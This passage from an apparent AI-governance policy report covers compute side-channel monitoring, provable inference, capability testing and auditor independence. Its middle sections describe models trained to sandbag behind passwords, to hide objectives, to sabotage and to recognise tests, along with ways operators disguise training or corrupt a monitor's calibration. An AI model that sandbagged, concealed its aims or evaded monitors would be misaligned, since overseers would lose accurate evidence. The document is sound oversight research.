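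The operator controls the software that produces these readings, so it could replace them with a recording of permitted work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped an external probe round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises. The fourth, which mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a check for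 the drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator who escaped detection would still need more chips or more time.

Both classifiers had to learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that was built from recordings of only the permitted work and raises an alarm whenever a chip does anything that looks different. This approach is harder to evade because the operator has to imitate specific declared workloads, not just avoid resembling training. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference on one chip. The monitor found all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

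The weak point of this method is the recording of permitted work. Inspectors will usually notice if they leave something out, because the monitor then raises constant alarms. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. In one test, replacing Kimpson's clean calibration recording with one that contained about 5 per cent training made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. Testing the monitor on a known example of ordinary training did not reveal the fault, because it still detected that example. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the chip while they record, which brings back the problem of access.

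False alarms would be a serious problem in a large data centre. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that appear to be training at the same time, as they would in a large training run. That would remove random errors, but not errors caused by an unusual permitted workload running on thousands of chips at once.

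A data centre could hide some work even if its power readings are accurate, because the same amount of energy can support different numbers of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses how an inspector could reduce this uncertainty, for example by checking the numerical precision of the calculations or rerunning the declared work. Sensors are therefore more likely to supplement the audit than to replace it.

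### Proving what data trained a model

Inspectors may also need to know what a model learned from, for instance if a treaty forbids training on detailed material about dangerous viruses. Choi and colleagues developed cheaper checks for this than rerunning large parts of the training. They ask the developer for a full transcript, including the data in order and the checkpoints, and then use a quirk of training. A model is temporarily better at predicting examples it has just seen. They measure this for any example as

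memorisation = average loss on text the model never saw − loss on the example

If the training transcript is accurate, the model's memorisation of a batch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after that batch. The jump will be missing or too small if the developer invented the checkpoint or trained on something else. Inspectors can test this on a small sample of the data from every segment. In experiments with GPT-2 and other small language models, these checks caught every kind of previously published attack, and some used as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute.

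Choi and colleagues also require the developer to fix the random seed and data order in advance. Otherwise the developer could start from the finished weights and construct a false training history that leads to them. They do not claim that their checks withstand every attack, and they assume that inspectors are allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them secret. The checks would probably miss a few forbidden documents among millions of permitted ones, so they are better suited to confirming the size of a training run than to enforcing a ban on a small body of dangerous material.

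### Proving which model gave an answer

Regulators who have approved one model need to know that the company is not serving another. In November 2026 Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof for each answer, which anyone can check against the commitment without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

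FlashProve works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes a checker about 20 seconds to verify. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

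Proving an answer takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as generating it, so no company could afford to prove every answer. An inspector could instead pick one in a thousand answers at random, after the company has sent them, and demand proofs of those. This would add about 7 to 9 per cent to the cost of serving the model. Rerunning those answers would be much cheaper, but unlike proving them, it requires a facility that both sides trust with the weights.

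A FlashProve proof also covers less than it may seem to. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, does not check the random choices a model makes when it writes, and lets a truncated answer pass as a complete, shorter one. Both systems replace the model's normal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies from run to run. This changes the model slightly, so that the most likely next token differs in about 7 to 9 per cent of cases with FlashProve and about 14 per cent with Sable. The proof therefore covers what users received only if the company serves the altered version.

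Sable proves every token of an answer, including the random choices, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer. A proof for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights costs about 6 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a company would reveal its weights after about 20,000 of them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system meant to prove answers from models as companies serve them, without changing the arithmetic.

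The Anthropic team proved that FlashProve's protocol is sound using Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working program all match. People still have to compare them by hand, and would have to do the same for any verification software that rival states wanted to rely on.

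Even a perfect proof that every public answer came from an approved model would not show how the company trained that model or what its other chips were doing. The company could be training a forbidden model on those chips, and detecting that would require compute accounting.

### What only a hostile trial could show

In the experiments on hidden training, the researchers who built the detector also chose the disguises. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. He used one chip and a model of 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. Rahman and Tajdari developed the disguises and the classifier together over five rounds and tested up to eight chips at once. A state could spend years learning to disguise its training and practise on thousands of its own chips.

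Paper studies are even less informative about seals, enclosures and people. An engineer can calculate how long it takes to check a hash, but not whether a technician will accept a bribe, whether a guard will delay inspectors at the gate, or whether the inspectors will still investigate alarms properly after a hundred false ones. The trusted facility might also have a flaw because a supplier altered a component before either side saw it.

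Baker and colleagues want companies and governments to run pilot programmes and to pay skilled teams to try to defeat the proposed systems. In a realistic trial, a company could hand a working cluster to one of these teams and reward it for every prohibited operation it completed unnoticed. The inspectors would not know whether or when the team was cheating, and the company would try to protect its real secrets from them throughout. The trial would produce the chance of catching a determined violator, a figure that inspection theory needs and nobody has for a whole data centre.

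Such a trial would have to be long. Even if the inspectors caught all of 30 separate attempts, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that they would catch at least about 90 per cent of similar ones. Any participating state would also have a reason to keep its best method secret.

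## Experiments on testing whether a model lacks a capability

If inspectors accounted for every chip in a data centre, they would know how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. To enforce a ban on models that help people build biological weapons, a regulator would need a test showing that a model lacks that ability. No such test exists, though some kinds of testing give much better evidence than others.

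### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Completing a task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers wrote poor prompts, made too few attempts or supplied the wrong tools. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set only a lower bound on capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have raised the score.

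The main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the model better supporting software without changing its weights, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. OpenAI was already selling the model at the time. A regulator who relied on the first test would have underestimated the model's first-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

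Repeating a test does not prove that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails 100 times in a row with a given prompt, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate with that prompt is below about 3 per cent. A user with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the public form, Fable 5, blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 to 56 per cent when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The higher score included an older Claude model's answers to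 the refused questions, so the gap does not measure what Fable 5 itself knew. But a regulator who tested only the public form could easily conclude that the model lacked a capability when a filter was blocking its answers.

How much it matters that tests can miss a capability depends on the danger. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think tests could work in principle, because testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Developers can help by giving testers a version without safeguards and letting them train it on the dangerous task. Testers lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. For a model that acts against its operators' wishes, testers would have to be as good at bringing out its abilities as the model is at using them, and it might use some that they never found.

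Many company policies also rely on early warning from simpler "precursor" skills, as Anthropic's first policy did. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous skill and its precursor may appear together if the same improvement produces both. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might also use information in its prompt to learn what it is missing. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of.

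### Models trained to hide their ability

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test. It might do so because its developer trained it to, or because it has learned that a low score has advantages. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether testers could detect sandbagging.

A red team of researchers prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tasks unless the input contained a kind of password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity puzzles. Oak's password was in the formatting of the list of tools it could use. It showed its full ability only when the list was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

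The other three models had no hidden abilities, but the red team made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, and another switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The third was a copy of a small model, which the red team made to seem larger by adding layers that had no effect.

A second group, the blue team, had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase it spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for patterns, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. The blue team classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

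Reading Cedar's answers did not help, because the red team had trained it to reproduce the smaller model's next-token probabilities, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's. Changing the prompt often raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. The probes did point to Cedar, but double negatives also set them off, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), notes that probes perform differently from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they were not built for.

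In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It mainly trained a suspect model repeatedly on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the blue team correctly flagged it. The team also cleared one of the honest models but still flagged the other two, one of which it had no time to train. It now missed Oak because it ran out of time to try the method on cybersecurity puzzles. It classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

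After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved puzzle and its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed the model. But one of the honest models had gained 10 points on a science test from the same treatment, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training did reliably bring out hidden ability, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging instead of trying to detect it. This suits a limit on capability, because the regulator needs to know what a model can do, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

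The method has a serious weakness for regulators. Training on other kinds of task brought out Cedar's abilities but not Oak's, so testers need a correct example of the task they are worried about. Few people should have a correct example of how to make a biological weapon, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has one for a task beyond the ability of any human expert.

A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also be harder to expose than one trained to underperform unless given a password. It could perform well on tasks it recognised as training and still sandbag elsewhere. It could also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce.

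The study had few models and only one blue team, so it cannot give a reliable rate of false alarms. In an earlier, easier trial, where the honest models had no misleading habits, the blue team flagged none of them and caught one of the two sandbaggers. False alarms may therefore depend largely on how odd ordinary models look, which a regulator does not control.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Related experiments concern models with a hidden aim or habit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

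Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3. Two prompting techniques had revealed information about the original model's secret in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples. The same techniques revealed almost nothing about the new model once the researchers had trained it to resist questioning. One pattern in the new model's internal activity appeared whenever it exploited the flaws, but also appeared in response to ordinary technical text. The researchers did not repeat the contest between teams, so they could not tell whether this pattern would have led anyone to the secret.

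In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models they had created, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well, partly because the agent often failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess.

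On the models most effectively trained to conceal, the agent succeeded only 22 per cent of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But the agent also had an advantage over a regulator, who would not know that every model had something to hide.

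The most encouraging result comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly in two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but the averages and summaries of some 2,100 test conversations obscured these examples. The saboteurs were not trained to hide from auditors, and one mentioned its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning.

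| Experiment | Did training teach concealment? | What auditors could use | Problem models found | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Yes | Prompts and internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Yes | The same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Marks and colleagues | Yes | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts for one | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
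| *AuditBench*, chat only | Yes | Prompts | In 35.5% of attempts | None included |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | Yes | Prompts, with a second AI model writing many of them | In 58% of attempts | None included |
| Treutlein and colleagues | No | Automated tests and a human reader | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In every experiment in the table, researchers had planted the problem and could check the answer. No comparable experiment covers a hidden aim that arose by accident in a frontier model, because nobody would know for certain that the aim was there.

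### Models that recognise tests

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if a model can tell the two apart and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 of real use, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models did so 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

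Companies report a similar trend in their system cards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely.

Models do not always say when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5 per cent of turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests, only the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test. In another 1.1 per cent, the model said so, with or without internal signs. Someone who read only its words would therefore have noticed about one in seven of the clear cases.

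The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since blatantly dangerous requests are easier both to refuse and to recognise as tests. In one episode the model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on their answers.

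Most of this research concerns how safely models behave rather than how well they perform on tests of ability. But a model would need to recognise a test in order to sandbag selectively. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A regulator should want evaluators to have that option, since a forced verdict would look like a clean result.

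### Whether a capability can be removed for good

If testers cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent, developers have three main ways to try to make sure of it. They can train a finished model to refuse certain requests, try to erase the dangerous knowledge from it, or filter the training data so that the model never learns it.

Refusal training changes how a model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. Erasure, or "unlearning", is meant to remove the knowledge itself. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activity that dangerous material normally produces. Both approaches can fail when someone who has the weights trains the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, have consistently undone existing protections of these kinds.

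Researchers tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. In the last stage of training, a less strict version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that this rule would have removed. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects.

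The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. In the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent, so a model could seem knowledgeable without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options.

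The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with the older protections. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring back the knowledge that had been filtered out.

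This is good evidence that filtering makes an ability harder to restore, but not that it removes the ability permanently. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than 0.1 per cent as much text as the original training, and a government could afford far more retraining than that. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

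Filtering had little effect when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, much as a search tool might, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks. But none of the defences withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may offer little extra help.

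Filtering training data is probably best suited to removing narrow bodies of fact. A model that has never read about certain viruses can still be useful to almost everyone. But finding software flaws and doing AI research depend on programming, and a model without that skill would lose much of its commercial value. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an international agreement might allow no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data to be code, a drastic restriction.

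When a developer filters training data, inspectors could check the filter and sample the data with the methods described earlier, though these could miss a few forbidden documents. Sandbagging cannot distort this evidence, because it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

### What a regulator can infer from a clean test

When testers fail to get a model to do something, the result shows only that they couldn't do it with the access, tools and time they had. How reassuring this is depends on who they were and what they tried. A week of chatting with the public version is weak evidence of what a hostile state could do with the model. The evidence is much stronger if testers had the weights, removed the safeguards, trained the model on correct examples of the task and still failed. It is stronger still if the model's original training data left out the relevant knowledge.

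A finding that a model lacks a capability can go out of date, because someone may publish a better way to use the model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo, or connect it to new tools. A regulator could therefore give each such finding an expiry date and require a new test whenever elicitation improves noticeably. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad result. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so there is a case for demanding stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights.

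A regulator could also set the legal limit below the level it considers dangerous, to account for abilities that testers missed. But nobody knows how wide the margin should be. A margin wide enough to cover a jump from 5 to 71 per cent would rule out many harmless models.

Tests, like inspections, are more useful for proving a breach than for proving compliance. Scher suggests that under an agreement to halt progress, outside evaluators could test new models for unexplained gains in ability. An unexplained gain would suggest that a developer had broken the limits on computing or research, which would give inspectors a reason to investigate. Finding no gain would prove little, and evaluators could not test a model that the developer kept secret.

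### Approving named models instead

Scher thinks a list of approved models may work better than a list of banned ones, because it is hard to rule out that a model has a forbidden ability. AI chips under inspection would run only approved models, and any new model would be forbidden until someone approved it, much as the MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

The list would make inspectors' work easier, because they would check whether a model is the one the regulator approved rather than judge what it can do. They could check this using a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The commitment would also let them detect retraining that undoes refusals and erasure, at least on chips they monitor.

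The regulator would still have to decide which models to approve, using the same imperfect tests, filters and safeguards. It could start with models that people have used widely for years, since their abilities are better known. But an approved model can become more capable without changes to its weights, through better supporting software or information in the prompt. The regulator might have to approve some of that software too, which would be a much larger task.

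Companies constantly adapt models for particular customers, and each adapted version would need its own approval. If approval took months, a hospital could not quickly fix a fault in its model. If the regulator approved small changes automatically, developers could restore a removed ability through a series of small changes.

Enforcing the approved list would also require chips to identify reliably which model they are running. Scher expects this to be difficult because AI companies use proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is digital rights management, which uses cryptography to stop people from copying films and software without permission, and Scher notes that it has a poor record. The list would not affect chips that inspectors do not know about, and a handful of those could run a forbidden model.

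## What studies of auditors in other industries found

Regulators who act on test results or inspection reports rely on the people who wrote them. A review is independent if the reviewed party cannot control the reviewers or suppress their findings. In many industries, companies instead choose and pay their own reviewers, and economists have measured how this affects the findings. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India.

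### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Most of the plants studied later had to hire a private firm to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in their waste water and smoke, and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

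Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
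- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as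 within the limit.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to between 5 and 6 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the reform also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). On one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal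 limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts of the reform together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence on two of them, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks, is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and audit firms whose work at a plant under the old system had recently been rechecked reported more accurately afterwards. The researchers expect the parts to depend on one another, because an auditor who faced no rechecks could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation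 for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not assigned.

About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did not change that. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to file. Honest auditors can make declarations more accurate, but they do little about parties that declare nothing. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes.

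### When a town cannot choose its auditor

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. Until 2011, mayors chose the accountants who checked their town's budget. The national government then replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that had already switched with towns still waiting.

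Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, fewer than 1 per cent lived in the town and about 1 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Towns with randomly chosen auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly because they collected more property tax from people who had been evading it. The effects were larger in towns where auditors had been most at risk of capture, such as those where an auditor had been a local resident.

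Even this reform changed several things at once, because the random draw also ended reappointment and brought in thousands of new auditors. Vannutelli also finds that the benefits increased with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off, because the people who know an organisation best may also be the closest to it. In 2019 large towns persuaded the national government to let them choose the head of their audit committee again, which suggests that politicians valued the choice.

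### Who pays the reviewer

A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the borrowers, or issuers, for its ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but then rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay high fees or had weak credit, where S&P had a greater conflict of interest.

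Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Issuers may share more information with an agency they pay. Charging investors instead does not remove the conflict of interest, because investors also have preferences about ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that these preferences can bias ratings, although scrutiny by the company's own investors can counteract the bias.

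Retailers that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations. Short, Toffel and Hugill (*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits by one large firm in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory at different times and accounted for the fact that later audits tend to find fewer problems.

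Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, and teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's training courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. Auditors found only slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and that difference could have been due to chance.

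These effects are far smaller than those in Gujarat, perhaps partly because all the auditors worked for a single firm with a reputation to protect. Nobody rechecked the factories, so Short and colleagues could count only what auditors reported, not what they missed. Who paid for each audit was also not randomly assigned, so the audits that factories paid for may have differed from the others in other ways. The result for training is encouraging because it suggests that reviewers can miss problems through lack of skill as well as lack of honesty, and skill is easier to obtain. In a second study of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions also improved more when auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring was cooperative in tone.

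### Inspectors who stay on site

Some regulators station their own staff permanently inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigned its first twenty resident inspectors to nuclear plants in 1978, after a trial that began in 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. An early NRC report to Congress says that residents walk around without an escort, fetch documents themselves and speak to any employee they need to. The NRC wanted to learn more about conditions at each plant, verify the operator's performance independently and respond faster to accidents.

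Congress worried from the start that one person could not understand a whole plant, and that daily contact with its staff would make inspectors less objective. The NRC replied to the first concern that resident inspectors do general inspections and specialists cover particular subjects. To protect objectivity, it limits inspectors to seven years at one plant and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with its staff (NRC, 2022). It also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, which can be awkward because they usually live in the same community. NRC (1997) still listed objectivity among the main concerns about the programme. All comparable sites have had resident inspectors since 1981, so it is hard to measure how much the inspectors improved safety or how much familiarity made them more lenient.

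Banking offers better evidence on both questions. Examiners are resident at all large American banks, and the largest have hundreds of full-time examiners each, according to the Bank Policy Institute. The institute is a lobby group that objects to the burden, and it calls its own evidence partly anecdotal. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research which found that examiners added information not in public data, and added more when they worked on site and were based nearby. This supports the case for putting reviewers inside a company.

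Bank examiners' conclusions depend partly on who employs them. Some banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare the two groups at the same banks. State examiners are more lenient, according to earlier research cited in *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026). According to the Columbia slides, stricter supervision closes failing banks sooner and at lower cost to the deposit insurer, but it also reduces lending.

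Capture can happen above the level of the examiner. In November 2024 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the main bank regulators. Examiners at two banks complained that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them. The FDIC rotated its examiners in charge but, unlike other regulators, did not require case managers for large banks to rotate after a few years. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reported that the GAO later repeated its call for rotation. An embedded reviewer's independence is therefore of limited use if a superior can rewrite the findings before anyone else reads them.

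### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives did checks on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

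Business Jet Traveler reports that, according to a congressional investigation, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation of MCAS but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The FAA was poorly placed to find the problem itself. World of Aviation reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

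*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by a captured regulator, the FAA. It also notes that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The investigators took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since a compliant model had crashed twice in five months.

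The case shows how a warning can get lost when a reviewer normally has to raise it through the company under review. It also shows that a regulator that delegates checking still needs enough staff of its own to understand the findings. However, one case cannot show how often delegation fails, and American aviation had an excellent safety record under the same system.

### Which features might carry over to AI

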